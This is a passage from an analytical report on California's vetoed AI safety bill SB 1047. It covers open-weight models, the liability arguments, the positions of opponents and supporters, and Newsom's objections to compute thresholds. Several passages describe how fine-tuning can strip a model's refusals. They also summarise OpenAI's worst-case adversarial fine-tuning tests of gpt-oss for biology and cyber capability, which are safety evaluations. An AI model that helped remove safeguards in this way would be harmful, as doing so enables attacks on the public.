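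From August, the Attorney General could seek these penalties only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. If a developer tested its model poorly but caused no such harm or threat, the remedy was an injunction (a court order to do something or to stop) instead of a fine, as Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* explained.

A developer would probably have worried more about damages than fines. The Attorney General could seek both, and the bill set no upper limit on monetary damages, including punitive damages. A cyberattack counted as a critical harm only if it caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, more than 33 times the maximum first penalty in the example.

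Developers could not use their licences to avoid this liability, because the final text voided any contract term that waived liability for a violation of the bill or shifted it to users in exchange for access. Open-source licences usually disclaim responsibility for what happens when people use the software, and Ball considered such waivers a key reason for open-source software's success. The bill departed from this practice, but the effect was limited because a licence binds only the people who accept it. A waiver would never have stopped a lawsuit by the victims of an attack, who had not agreed to anything.

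### The argument that liability barred open release

The journalist Timothy B. Lee made the full argument in *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* (Understanding AI, July 2024). Meta trains its Llama models to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks or bomb-making, but anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune the refusals away, and Meta probably can't stop them. The bill made Meta responsible for the risk from these modified versions. Lee concluded that the only way to comply might be to withhold the weights.

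Meta's largest model at the time was not affected, since it had taken 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, less than half the threshold. Lee was worried about the next generation of models.

He was right that fine-tuning can remove safeguards. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning reduced refusals in one of OpenAI's models to nearly zero without much loss of ability.

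Once a developer has released a model's weights, it can't prevent others from removing the model's refusals. But a model without those refusals can help with an attack only if it is capable of doing so. The developer decides what abilities the model has at release, and can publish a weaker model, wait until defences improve, or offer the strongest version only as a hosted service.

The developer also has limited control over this. OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half before training its open-weight model gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model's performance in biology was about what they would have expected without the cut. Making a model less dangerous in one field while keeping it useful in others is harder than withholding it.

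Lee was mostly right that the bill counted the remaining risk against the original developer. The safeguards duty and the ban on release both covered derivatives, apart from the possible gap for cheap fine-tunes. The Chamber of Progress, a trade association, went further, saying the bill forced developers to guard against "every conceivable harm" by third parties who used their models, in a passage quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's April 2024 analysis. This exaggerated even the early text, which required "reasonable safeguards" against a short list of catastrophes.

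Ball raised a subtler problem with the signed statement that developers had to send the Attorney General each year. The statement had to assess the risk that the developer's safety protocol would not be enough to prevent critical harm, including harm from derivatives. A developer that had published its weights would have to admit that strangers could undo its safeguards, and Ball expected opponents to use these statements against open models. This is plausible, although a company that kept its weights private would have to discuss theft and misuse in the same statement.

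The weakest step in the argument is the conclusion. The bill banned releasing a model only if the risk that it would help cause a catastrophe was unreasonable, so the conclusion depends on what counts as unreasonable.

Lee compared models to trucks. A truck filled with fertiliser and diesel fuel can become a bomb, but nobody would want to ban trucks just because their manufacturers can't guarantee how people will use them. He thought the same could be true of an AI model that helped some people attack computer systems and many more defend them. He was troubled that the bill did not clearly allow a company to argue that a model's benefits outweighed its risks.

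The ordinary meaning of "unreasonable" goes some way to answering this. In negligence law, courts often weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. The American judge Learned Hand put this as a formula in 1947. A person is negligent for not taking a precaution if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution is keeping the weights private, B includes what researchers, small companies and other users lose by not having them.

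Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a leading open-weight model adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a cyberattack that causes $500 million of damage. The expected loss is $500,000, and the model's benefits would almost certainly exceed that. Now suppose the release instead adds the same chance of an engineered pandemic that kills a million people. At $10 million per life, the expected loss is $10 billion, and the release is much harder to defend. The same standard would have permitted the first release and probably forbidden the second, even though both models could help cause a critical harm.

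No developer could do this calculation with confidence, because nobody has good estimates of P. Lee argued that when a law has several possible meanings, and some of them could cost a company millions of dollars, careful lawyers will advise against taking the chance. Ball similarly complained that the bill did not address safeguards that make a model perform worse. A court could interpret flexible words like "reasonable" to account for this loss of performance, but only after the developer had made its decision and something had gone wrong. The bill could therefore have discouraged some releases that a court would later have approved, which would be a serious drawback even if the bill did not bar open release.

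Mowshowitz objected to calls for a developer's responsibility to end as soon as anyone fine-tuned its model, saying this would amount to having no rules for open models at all. A developer could train a dangerous model to refuse a few requests, publish it, and disclaim all responsibility when someone removed the refusals for a few hundred dollars. This is a good reason not to exempt every modified copy, but it doesn't settle which copies to exempt, and Mowshowitz was willing to negotiate over that.

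### What negligence law already required

Defenders of SB 1047 also said that developers already owed a duty of care. Section 1714 of California's Civil Code, which the Senate Judiciary Committee cited as existing law, makes people responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill". The section-by-section summary concluded that the bill merely provided "more clarity than existing tort law". The bill also left other legal duties in place, so victims could still have brought their own negligence claims.

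This weakens the argument that SB 1047 created a new kind of legal risk for open-source developers. A company that helped cause a catastrophe by carelessly publishing a model could expect lawsuits with or without the bill.

The summary understated what the bill added. A negligence claim normally requires someone to have suffered harm, but SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General sue before any harm occurred. It would also have introduced fines and required testing and written records that lawyers could use in a later case. Most important for open weights, it would have greatly weakened the defence that a developer isn't responsible for a stranger's deliberate crime, because it required developers to guard against that kind of misuse. In an ordinary negligence case, that defence can be strong, though it sometimes fails, particularly if the crime was foreseeable.

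Ball compared the bill to an imaginary 1984 law that made computer manufacturers responsible for any major harm done with a computer. The comparison leaves out the bill's requirements of unreasonable risk and material contribution, without which the bill would have been extreme. But statutes rarely hold the maker of a general-purpose tool responsible for what strangers do after altering it, as the comparison suggests.

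### Harm compared with what

Many open-source advocates wanted the law to consider only marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. SB 1047 did this in part. The April draft counted a capability as hazardous only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". The final text replaced this test with an exclusion for public information and a requirement that the model materially enable the harm.

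The public-information exclusion compared a model's output only with sources "other than a covered model or covered model derivative". Dangerous information would not have counted as publicly accessible just because a rival had already released a covered model that provided it. A smaller model below the bill's thresholds would have counted as another source.

By leaving covered models out of the comparison, the bill prevented one company's release from excusing the next. Suppose each model were instead compared with everything already released, and we could score how much help a model gives an attacker. Ten releases that each raised the score by 5 percent would together raise it by about 63 percent, yet each developer could truthfully say that it had added very little. Open-weight developers could still fairly call the bill's rule harsh, since withholding a model does little good if people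 can download an equivalent one. However, a developer could have raised the equivalent model when arguing about causation.

### OpenAI's test of the worst case

SB 1047's testing duty would have made little sense unless developers could estimate what others could do with a modified model. In August 2025, almost a year after the veto, OpenAI published a test of this kind for gpt-oss. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) said that a rigorous assessment of an open release should include "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model", which is close to what SB 1047 would have required of a developer's testing procedure.

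Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI pointed out that developers of earlier open-weight models had mainly reported how often the published version refused unsafe requests, which reveals little about a version that someone has deliberately altered. They therefore fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and compared the results with other models. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

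Even after this fine-tuning, gpt-oss did worse overall than OpenAI's closed model o3 on the company's internal tests. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" capability level in both fields. In biology, "High" means a model gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could otherwise get, in creating known biological threats. On separate biology tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3.

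The researchers also assessed marginal risk by comparing gpt-oss with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. In biology, the altered gpt-oss was generally more capable than these models, but on most tests at least one of them already did about as well as the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI planned to publish. The researchers concluded that the release might add a little biological capability but would not significantly advance what was available. They did not give the rival models the same fine-tuning, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with them. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

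The study is good evidence against the claim that a developer cannot test for other people's modifications. OpenAI ran such tests and used the results to decide about a release, at a cost that any company able to spend $100 million on training could afford. The study is weaker evidence that a developer could have met SB 1047's standard for every derivative. An attacker with a seven-figure budget spends less than $10 million, while in the worked example the original developer was responsible for fine-tunes costing up to $22.5 million. The researchers also had OpenAI's own training tools and expertise, which a smaller developer might lack. OpenAI was judging its own product, though its internal safety advisory group reviewed the work and SecureBio took part in some of the tests.

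The result was also comfortable for OpenAI because gpt-oss was less capable than models it already offered as hosted services, including ChatGPT Agent, which it was by then treating as "High" in biology. If a developer's tests had shown that a covered model could reach that level after modification, publishing its weights under SB 1047 would have been legally dangerous, and the developer's own records would have been some of the best evidence against it. Supporters of the bill wanted developers to withhold the weights in that situation. Lee accepted that this would make sense if large models were as dangerous as the bill's sponsors believed, but he doubted they were.

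## Who opposed SB 1047 and what they asked for

Lee and Ball wrote as individual commentators. Organised groups also tried to change or stop SB 1047, but they wanted different things. Open-source organisations mostly asked for amendments. Academics took both sides, and those who opposed the bill had no common list of changes. Investors wanted the law not to regulate model development.

Most of their letters date from August 2024. Wiener announced his last major amendments on 15 August, and the legislature wrote them into the bill over the following week.

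### Open-source organisations

On 8 August, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) sent Wiener a joint letter. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, EleutherAI is a nonprofit that trains and publishes models, and Hugging Face runs a website where developers share open-weight models. They welcomed the bill's proposal for CalCompute, a public computing cluster. They did not ask Wiener to withdraw the rest of the bill, but they wanted "significant changes" to its structure.

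Their main complaint was that developers would have to vouch for things they could not control. They argued that the maker of a word processor can't promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. The comparison made the bill sound broader than it was, since a ransom note is far from a catastrophe and a word processor adds almost nothing to the crime. Their better argument was that developers would have to invade users' privacy to police how they use a general-purpose tool.

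The AI Alliance, a coalition that IBM and Meta launched, opposed the bill more firmly. *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, which the coalition published in May, asked the legislature to regulate risky applications of AI instead of the development of models. If the legislature kept the bill's structure, the coalition wanted three changes: an exemption that open-source developers could realistically use, duties limited to copies the developer controls, and specific exceptions for open-source models. Before Newsom's decision, it said again that its concerns remained and argued for a veto.

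### Academics on both sides

Fei-Fei Li, who later co-led Newsom's expert group, was the best-known academic critic. In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* (Li, 2024), she asked for no particular amendment, but she wanted AI policy to support open-source development, set uniform rules and build consumer confidence, and she offered to work with Wiener. Her article appeared on 6 August, and the amendments later that month partly addressed two of her complaints, about liability and the "kill switch".

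In the same week, researchers at seven University of California campuses published a statement against the bill, which postdoctoral researchers and graduate students from Stanford and the University of Southern California also signed. According to the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), the signers feared that developers would release fewer open models, objected to the "unscientific nature of AI risk forecasting", and thought the bill's near-term exemptions for open-weight models were insufficient. CalChamber opposed the bill and chose which passages to quote, so its account may not represent the whole statement. The passages it quoted contain no proposed amendments.

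Other academics supported the bill just as publicly. On 7 August, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called it the "bare minimum for effective regulation" in their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for work on deep learning. Russell, Yu, Hinton and colleagues (2024) later wrote a longer letter to Newsom, *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*.

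In September, *Open Letter* (Stoica, Gonzalez, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) asked Newsom to veto SB 1047. It had 228 signatures, including a few duplicates, and most came from company founders, engineers and investors. The first signatories of both this letter and the academics' letter of support were Berkeley professors, so neither side could claim to speak for California's researchers.

### Investors and their allies

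Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI developers, wrote to Wiener on 2 August in reply to a letter in which, by the firm's account, he had called its claims misleading and its authors fearmongers. Most of the reply argued against the bill as a whole, including on constitutional grounds. The firm said SB 1047 would burden trade with other states far more than the local benefits justified, which the Constitution does not allow.

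The firm's one specific request was to reconsider the risk statement that developers had to sign under penalty of perjury. The statement required judgements about future harms, and the firm feared that an executive who left out some remote disaster could be prosecuted. It conceded that perjury requires a wilful falsehood, which made prosecution for an honest mistake less likely. But it expected lawyers to list every conceivable danger, which would make the statements less informative. It cited research on financial reporting that found analysts make worse decisions when companies disclose too much.

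The firm's claim that SB 1047 would directly regulate start-ups was much weaker. The firm said early-stage AI companies "routinely" spend more than $100 million on training, but as evidence it cited several that had raised that much from investors. A company can raise $100 million without spending it all on the computing power for one model.

The letter also warned that at least three existing models, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Llama 3.1, exceeded the bill's threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. That threshold applied only to people fine-tuning a covered model. The threshold for original models, including these three, was 10^26 FLOP.

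Andreessen Horowitz was right that training runs were growing fast. It cited an estimate that the computing power used to train models was increasing 4.1 times a year. Starting from the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP of Meta's largest model, a developer growing at that rate would reach 10^26 in

ln(10 ÷ 3.8) ÷ ln(4.1) ≈ 0.69 years, or about eight months.

But the firm also relied on Moore's law, the observation that computing keeps getting cheaper. Cheaper computing would have kept more start-ups outside the bill, because it covered only models that used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million. At $7.5 million per 10^25 FLOP, the price in the earlier fine-tuning example, a model using 10^26 FLOP would cost $75 million, which is below the bill's cost threshold. If the price halved, a company could use about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP before reaching $100 million.

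The letter identified a real gap in the shutdown duty. The firm complained that the duty applied to derivatives only if they were under a developer's control, but had no such limit for covered models. This description matches the Assembly committee's June wording, which suggests the text had not changed by 2 August. If so, the legislature added the missing limit on 19 or 22 August. The timing is consistent with Wiener having listened to the firm, though other critics had raised the shutdown problem since spring.

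The start-up investor Y Combinator also criticised the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024). Eight trade associations and think tanks, including the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, signed the letter in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*.

### Financial and professional interests

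Several people in this debate had a stake in the outcome. Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups, including open-source AI developers. Longterm Wiki, an online database, lists the firm among the funders of World Labs, the AI start-up that Li co-founded, though the database's own check could not verify its entry on her. *All Eyes on Sacramento*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary (Kohler, 2024), also mentioned reports that Li was developing a start-up. Several people from Andreessen Horowitz signed the veto letter, as did Yann LeCun, who gave his professorship at New York University as his affiliation but was also Meta's chief AI scientist.

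The bill's academic supporters had ties of their own. Wiener's office helped arrange Bengio's reply to Li in Fortune, according to a note on the article. Some signatories of the academics' letter worked at centres that study AI safety or existential risk, including Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. They could expect more attention, and perhaps more funding, if governments took these risks seriously. Such ties are a reason to check a person's claims, as with the investors' figures above, but they don't show the claims are wrong.

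### Which requests succeeded

The AI Alliance made its requests in the spring, so the legislature had dealt with some of them before August. The outcomes below reflect the bill's final text.

| Who asked | Request | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face | Define "reasonable assurance" more clearly | Wiener replaced it with "reasonable care", which courts already apply |
| Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face | Reconsider the tests required for derivatives | Partly met: developers still had to test for modifications, but to the lower standard |
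| Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face | Require regular updates to the size thresholds, after outside consultation | Partly met: a state agency had to update the computing thresholds as the technology changed |
| Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face | Broaden the definition of an open-source model | Of little consequence, because developers' duties did not depend on it |
| AI Alliance | Make the exemption from the main duties workable | Refused: the Assembly committee removed the exemption in June |
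| AI Alliance | Limit duties to copies the developer controls | Met for shutdown, but not for safeguards or the ban on release |
| AI Alliance | Add exceptions for open-source models | Refused, after a short-lived exclusion from shutdown in June |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Reconsider the penalty of perjury | Wiener removed it |
| Andreessen Horowitz and the AI Alliance | Regulate harmful uses instead of development | Refused |

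The legislature refused the requests that would have exempted open-weight developers from the bill's main duties. It was more willing to change how strict a duty was or how the state would enforce it.

People other than open-source critics also influenced the August changes. The AI company Anthropic had said in July that it could not support the bill without amendments. Wiener said the changes Anthropic suggested built on earlier ones he had made for the open-source community, according to GovTech's *Congressional Democrats Urge Veto of California AI Bill*. He also told KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, that he had amended the bill largely to improve its chances with lawmakers and Newsom while the state faced a large budget deficit.

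### The members of Congress

On 7 August Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, asked the legislature to put the bill aside for further study. In her letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), she argued that developers would stop releasing open models if the law held them liable for misuse. She also repeated the "kill switch" objection. Li had made both points in Fortune the day before, but Lofgren did not cite her.

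Lofgren relied instead on a paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues on the effects of open models, and on a report from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency. In July the agency had advised the government not to restrict open-weight models for now, but to monitor them for signs of danger. This advice was relevant at the time, but it did not mean that future models would be safe to release, and SB 1047 applied to models larger than any then available.

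Representative Ro Khanna followed with a statement on 13 August, and two days later eight California Democrats, including Lofgren and Khanna, wrote to Newsom. They criticised the bill's focus on extreme risks and said methods for understanding AI were still at a very early stage.

After the amendments, Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, another California Democrat who sat on a House AI task force, wrote to Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). They praised the "great improvements" in the bill, particularly its new public reporting requirements, but still opposed it. This time they cited Mozilla's statement on openness and academic papers critical of AI safety research. They also wrote that their staff regularly consulted open-source developers, venture capitalists and academics.

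Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed" in a statement that cited both Lofgren and Li. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce then cited Lofgren and Khanna in a letter to Newsom on 22 August, and CalChamber quoted Li, Lofgren and the University of California researchers in one article. The number of letters therefore overstates how many people had assessed the bill independently.

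### University research

Li's most distinctive argument was that few universities can afford to train a leading model, so researchers who want to study its internals depend on the weights that companies release. Joseph Gonzalez, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the veto letter, said that safety research itself needs open models.

Li also feared that the bill would regulate universities directly if public investment let them train models above the threshold. That was possible, but a university that could spend $100 million on computing for one model could presumably afford to test it.

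Russell and colleagues conceded that open-weight models, which many of them worked with every day, make some research easier. They also accepted that the bill might make developers think harder before releasing one. But they thought some future models could carry more risk than benefit, as researchers in other fields sometimes conclude about their own projects. In *Yoshua Bengio: California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024), Bengio described himself as a lifelong supporter of open source but did not think it was always good.

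Bengio's example was an open model that people were using to generate child sexual abuse material on a massive scale. The terms of use forbade this, but the developer could not take the model back. SB 1047 would not have helped, because this kind of abuse fell outside the bill's definition of critical harm.

The bill would not have taken away any model that researchers were already using. The AI Alliance acknowledged in May that nobody had openly released a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. It feared that the bill would freeze open development at its 2024 level, which would have become a serious problem for universities as closed models improved. But developers could still have released larger models if the risk was reasonable, so the loss to research depended on how many releases the bill would have prevented or discouraged, and neither side had an estimate of that number.

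### Whether compliance would favour large companies

Andreessen Horowitz argued that large software companies have "armies of lawyers" to prepare the sworn risk statements, while start-ups would have to hire expensive outside counsel. It also said the bill's testing and audit requirements would burden start-ups more than established companies. Some signatories of the veto letter called the bill regulatory capture, meaning that big companies were using the law to keep out competitors.

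Bengio replied that a bill limited to models costing more than $100 million would not burden small companies. This is a strong answer on direct costs. If testing and an outside audit cost $3 million, a figure invented for illustration, they would add at most 3 percent to the cost of computing for a covered model. The capture theory also does not easily explain who took which side. Kohler lists Google and OpenAI among the bill's opponents, although both had large legal departments and sold access to closed models.

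Lofgren made a better version of the argument. Small companies can use advanced models because larger companies give them away. If the larger companies stop, small companies lose that access even though the bill never applied to them, and they would have to rent a closed model from a potential competitor. The $100 million threshold doesn't prevent this, because the company deciding whether to release the weights is above it.

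Russell and colleagues did not deny that some releases might stop, but they thought a law could also make competition fairer. Without one, a company that spends months on safety tests can lose customers to a rival that skips them. A legal duty to test applies to both. This is a good argument about large developers, but fairer competition among them does little for a small company that has lost access to a free model.

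### Regulating uses instead of models

The *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), from the trade association NetChoice and its allies, said the August amendments could not fix the bill's "fundamental problem", which was that it regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that making biological weapons and carrying out large cyberattacks were already federal crimes. It said technology law has usually applied once a company offers a product to consumers, which has left American companies free to experiment.

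This approach makes sense for many uses of AI. If a bank uses a model to reject loan applications unfairly, a regulator can inspect the bank's decisions and fine it, no matter who trained the model. The bank is easy to find and wants to stay in business.

Russell and colleagues asked what the "application" is when a malicious person who ignores the law uses a model to cause mass harm. When an attacker runs an open-weight model at home, there is no intermediary, such as a bank or software company, for a regulator to supervise. The state can punish the attacker afterwards, but that won't undo the harm, and the threat of punishment may not deter someone willing to die in the attack. The academics wanted to place responsibility on whoever could best prevent the harm, which here may be the developer.

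Lofgren and Eshoo wanted federal rules on the physical tools needed to make biological and chemical weapons. An attacker with perfect instructions still needs materials and equipment, and controls on these work whichever model the attacker used and wherever its developer is based. This is the best argument for regulating something other than models, but it is weaker for cyberattacks, which may need only a computer and an internet connection.

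Opponents also argued that a model released in another state would still reach California over the internet. Wiener said the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, so a company could not avoid it by moving its headquarters. A developer that did no business in the state could still have released its model without complying, but few companies able to spend $100 million on training would want to give up the California market.

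Li and Lofgren also complained that the bill ignored existing harms, such as deepfakes and discrimination. According to Kohler, Wiener replied that other bills before the legislature addressed many of these. That adequately answers their complaint, since one bill doesn't have to cover every risk.

### The state of the science

Lofgren mainly argued that nobody yet knew how to measure the dangers the bill addressed. Developers had no standardised tests to determine with confidence whether a model could cause a critical harm. She added that the bill required companies to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, and that this guidance did not exist.

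In *Setting the Record Straight*, Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, called the claim about NIST false. It said the bill did not make the guidance binding and that NIST had published detailed recommendations in July. The recommendations were still a draft, so Lofgren was right that the standards were unfinished.

Russell and colleagues replied more generally that the largest developers had already promised, at a summit in Seoul, to test their models for severe risks and not to release a model if they could not keep those risks below set limits. If the companies could do this voluntarily, the academics saw no reason to keep it optional. They also thought a flexible standard suited an immature science, because what counts as reasonable care changes as tests improve. Wiener added that a legislature that waits for complete standards will never act.

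The reply works better for the final text than for the earlier drafts, because under the final text a developer could have shown reasonable care by using the best tests available, even poor ones. Immature science also makes it harder to know that a model is safe, so it isn't by itself a reason to release one. However, poor tests would have left developers and courts arguing about which risks were reasonable.

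Lofgren and Eshoo also cited a paper in which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue that sudden jumps in a model's abilities can result from how researchers score the tests. They used it as evidence that AI safety research was unsettled. But if abilities improve gradually, developers should find it easier to predict what their next model can do, which weakens the case that testing is premature.

### The division, the board and CalCompute

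Earlier drafts would have created a Frontier Model Division, a state office to issue guidance and receive developers' safety certifications. Andreessen Horowitz objected that, starting in 2027, the office would have almost unlimited discretion to redefine covered models. Mozilla and its co-signatories shared this concern but wanted to give the office clearer instructions, not abolish it.

In August, Wiener removed the division, which answered the business groups' complaint about a new regulator and avoided the expense of a new office during a deficit. Kohler says the amendments gave enforcement to the Attorney General and gave the existing Government Operations Agency other tasks, such as updating the computing thresholds. The state would also have a nine-member board, with one seat reserved for someone from the open-source community.

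The proposed CalCompute cluster was meant to help researchers and start-ups that could not afford enough computing power. Mozilla, EleutherAI, Hugging Face and Lofgren all supported it, but the R Street Institute's coalition complained that the legislature had reduced it to a "mere feasibility study", and Lofgren and Eshoo noted that its funding remained unclear. Even a working cluster would not have replaced open-weight models. Researchers with free computing time would still need a model to study, and training a leading one from scratch takes far more computing power than they would have.

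Russell Wald, of the Stanford institute that Li co-directed, dismissed the changes as more "optics than substance". That is a fair description of the board seat and CalCompute, neither of which reduced an open-weight developer's duties. The other amendments were substantive, since "reasonable care" was an easier standard to meet and the limits on fines reduced the penalties for failing to meet it. But the amendments left the duties about modified copies largely in place, and those had been the open-source groups' most serious objection.

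## Newsom's veto and the argument about model size

SB 1047 reached Newsom with its duties about modified copies largely intact. He vetoed it on 29 September 2024, a day before his deadline. In his veto message, he did not mention open source, shutdown or derivative models.

### The reasons Newsom gave

Newsom objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous". He said the central question was whether to regulate by cost and computation or by a system's "actual risks".

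He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether people would use a system in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. Finally, he wanted rules based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not define this phrase, but it presumably means measuring what models can do as they improve and projecting from there.

Newsom still supported regulation. He wrote that California might well have to act without Congress, that "safety protocols must be adopted", and that consequences for bad actors must be "clear and enforceable". SB 1047's central requirement was to write and follow a safety protocol, so he accepted much of what the bill was trying to do.

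Newsom's complaint about use comes closest to what the open-source critics wanted, since the AI Alliance had asked the legislature to regulate risky applications instead of models. The law firm Covington & Burling compared his position to the similar approach in Colorado's AI law. But his three criteria suit everyday harms better than catastrophes. They would miss a private attacker who ignores the law, which is the case Russell and colleagues had raised against regulating uses.

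Newsom's demand for evidence has a similar problem. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, so the evidence would have to come from testing models. The bill he vetoed would have required developers to do that testing and keep detailed records of it.

### The argument about size

Newsom's argument about size has four steps:

1. SB 1047 regulated only the largest and most expensive models.
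2. Smaller models may become just as dangerous.
3. A law that misses dangerous models gives the public a false sense of security.
4. The governor should therefore veto the bill.

Newsom was correct that SB 1047 focused on the most expensive models. A state agency could have changed the bill's computing threshold from 2027, but a model would still have had to cost more than $100 million to be covered.

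The second step was a reasonable prediction. A model trained only on genetic sequences might help design a virus while using a tiny fraction of the computing power of a general chatbot. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI allowed for this by setting a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP for most models but 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences.

General models can also gain abilities without more training. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord pointed out that someone can use far more computing power when running a model, for instance by letting it work on a problem for much longer. He considered increases as large as 100,000 times on a few important tasks. At that scale, an answer that ordinarily costs one cent would cost $1,000, which is too much for a public chatbot but affordable for an attacker who needs ten good answers. Ord added that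 many current techniques stop helping well before that point. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes other ways to reach advanced capabilities below a training threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model and reusing parts of existing ones.

The third step is weaker. Suppose two dangerous models appear, one above the threshold and one below it. SB 1047 would have required the first model's developer to test it and add safeguards. Without the bill, neither developer has to. The bill would have left people less safe only if it made them so much less careful about the second model that the added risk outweighed the benefit of the rules on the first. Newsom gave no evidence that this would happen.

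Even if the first three steps are right, the fourth doesn't follow. Newsom could have signed the bill and asked for a second law on smaller models. A veto makes sense if the bill itself would have done harm, and he hinted at this when he wrote that it might curtail innovation. That remark is the closest his veto message gets to the open-source objection, but it would apply equally to companies that keep their weights private.

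### What a lower threshold would have done

The simplest way to fix a law that misses small dangerous models is to lower its threshold. The table shows the effect of doing so, assuming the price from the earlier fine-tuning example, $7.5 million per 10^25 FLOP, and the same invented figure of $3 million for testing and an outside audit.

| Threshold | Computing cost of a model at the threshold | Testing and audit as a share of that cost |
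|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | $75 million | 4% |
| 10^25 FLOP | $7.5 million | 40% |
| 10^24 FLOP | $750,000 | 400% |

Testing a smaller model might cost less, but the burden would stay constant only if testing costs fell as fast as training costs. The legislature would also have had to drop or greatly reduce the $100 million cost threshold, the bill's main protection for start-ups and universities.

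The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which would have covered Meta's largest Llama model, an open-weight model that SB 1047 left out. This lower threshold would also cover many more developers over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, compared with 81 above 10^26.

Newsom's stated reason for the veto conflicts with the open-source objection, because his point about small models implies more regulation of the small developers whom the bill's critics wanted to protect. A special threshold for biology models would avoid most of this conflict, but it would still affect academic laboratories, which often publish their models' weights.

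Some of the veto's supporters praised it for nearly the opposite of Newsom's stated reason. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Nancy Pelosi thanked him for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia", rather than big tech, to dominate. Astral Codex Ten claimed that nobody wanted the bill rejected for leaving out small models. The blog had supported the bill and was not a neutral judge, but neither the open-source groups nor Andreessen Horowitz had asked for the bill to cover smaller models.

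Earlier versions of SB 1047 had partly dealt with Newsom's concern. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* noted that these versions also covered models below the threshold if their capabilities were similar to those of models above it. The final bill had no such provision, which made it easier for small developers to know that the law did not apply to them but left the gap that Newsom criticised.

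### The case for a compute threshold

A regulator that wants to judge models by their actual risks first has to decide which models to examine. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argued that training compute was the best available way to choose. It correlates with capability and risk, and outsiders can verify it. Developers can also estimate it before training starts, but they can't test for dangerous abilities until there is a model to test.

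Without a threshold, every developer would have to test every new model. Transformer argued that this would ruin many start-ups and waste effort on thousands of models that were very unlikely to be dangerous. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, similarly lists protecting small companies, universities and individual researchers as one advantage of a threshold.

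These defenders want to use compute only as a first filter. Developers above the threshold would test their models, and the results would determine any restrictions. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) makes the same distinction and warns against using compute alone for high-stakes decisions such as whether a model is safe enough to release.

SB 1047 mostly followed this plan. Its thresholds determined who had to test, but the ban on release depended on whether the risk was unreasonable. Newsom therefore misdescribed the bill when he contrasted computing power with "actual risks", because it used both. His criticism applied better to the bill's other duties, since a developer of a covered model needed a shutdown capability and annual audits even if its tests found nothing dangerous.

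Compute is also an imperfect proxy for risk, as Heim and Koessler accepted, and a fixed threshold gets worse with time. As training methods improve, smaller models can acquire abilities that once required 10^26 FLOP. More models also cross the threshold each year, including some that are no longer among the most advanced. Transformer suggested also counting the computing power used to run a model, but a developer who has published the weights can't know how much other people will use. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by the expert group that Newsom announced on the day of the veto, called thresholds a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what regulators can measure.

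### What Newsom said before the veto

Newsom had mentioned open source in public twelve days earlier, on 17 September, when he spoke with Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, at its Dreamforce conference in San Francisco. *California Governor's desk overflows with AI bills* (Lazzaro, 2024) reports that he said SB 1047 was difficult because of its "outsized impact" and "the chilling effect, particularly in the open source community".

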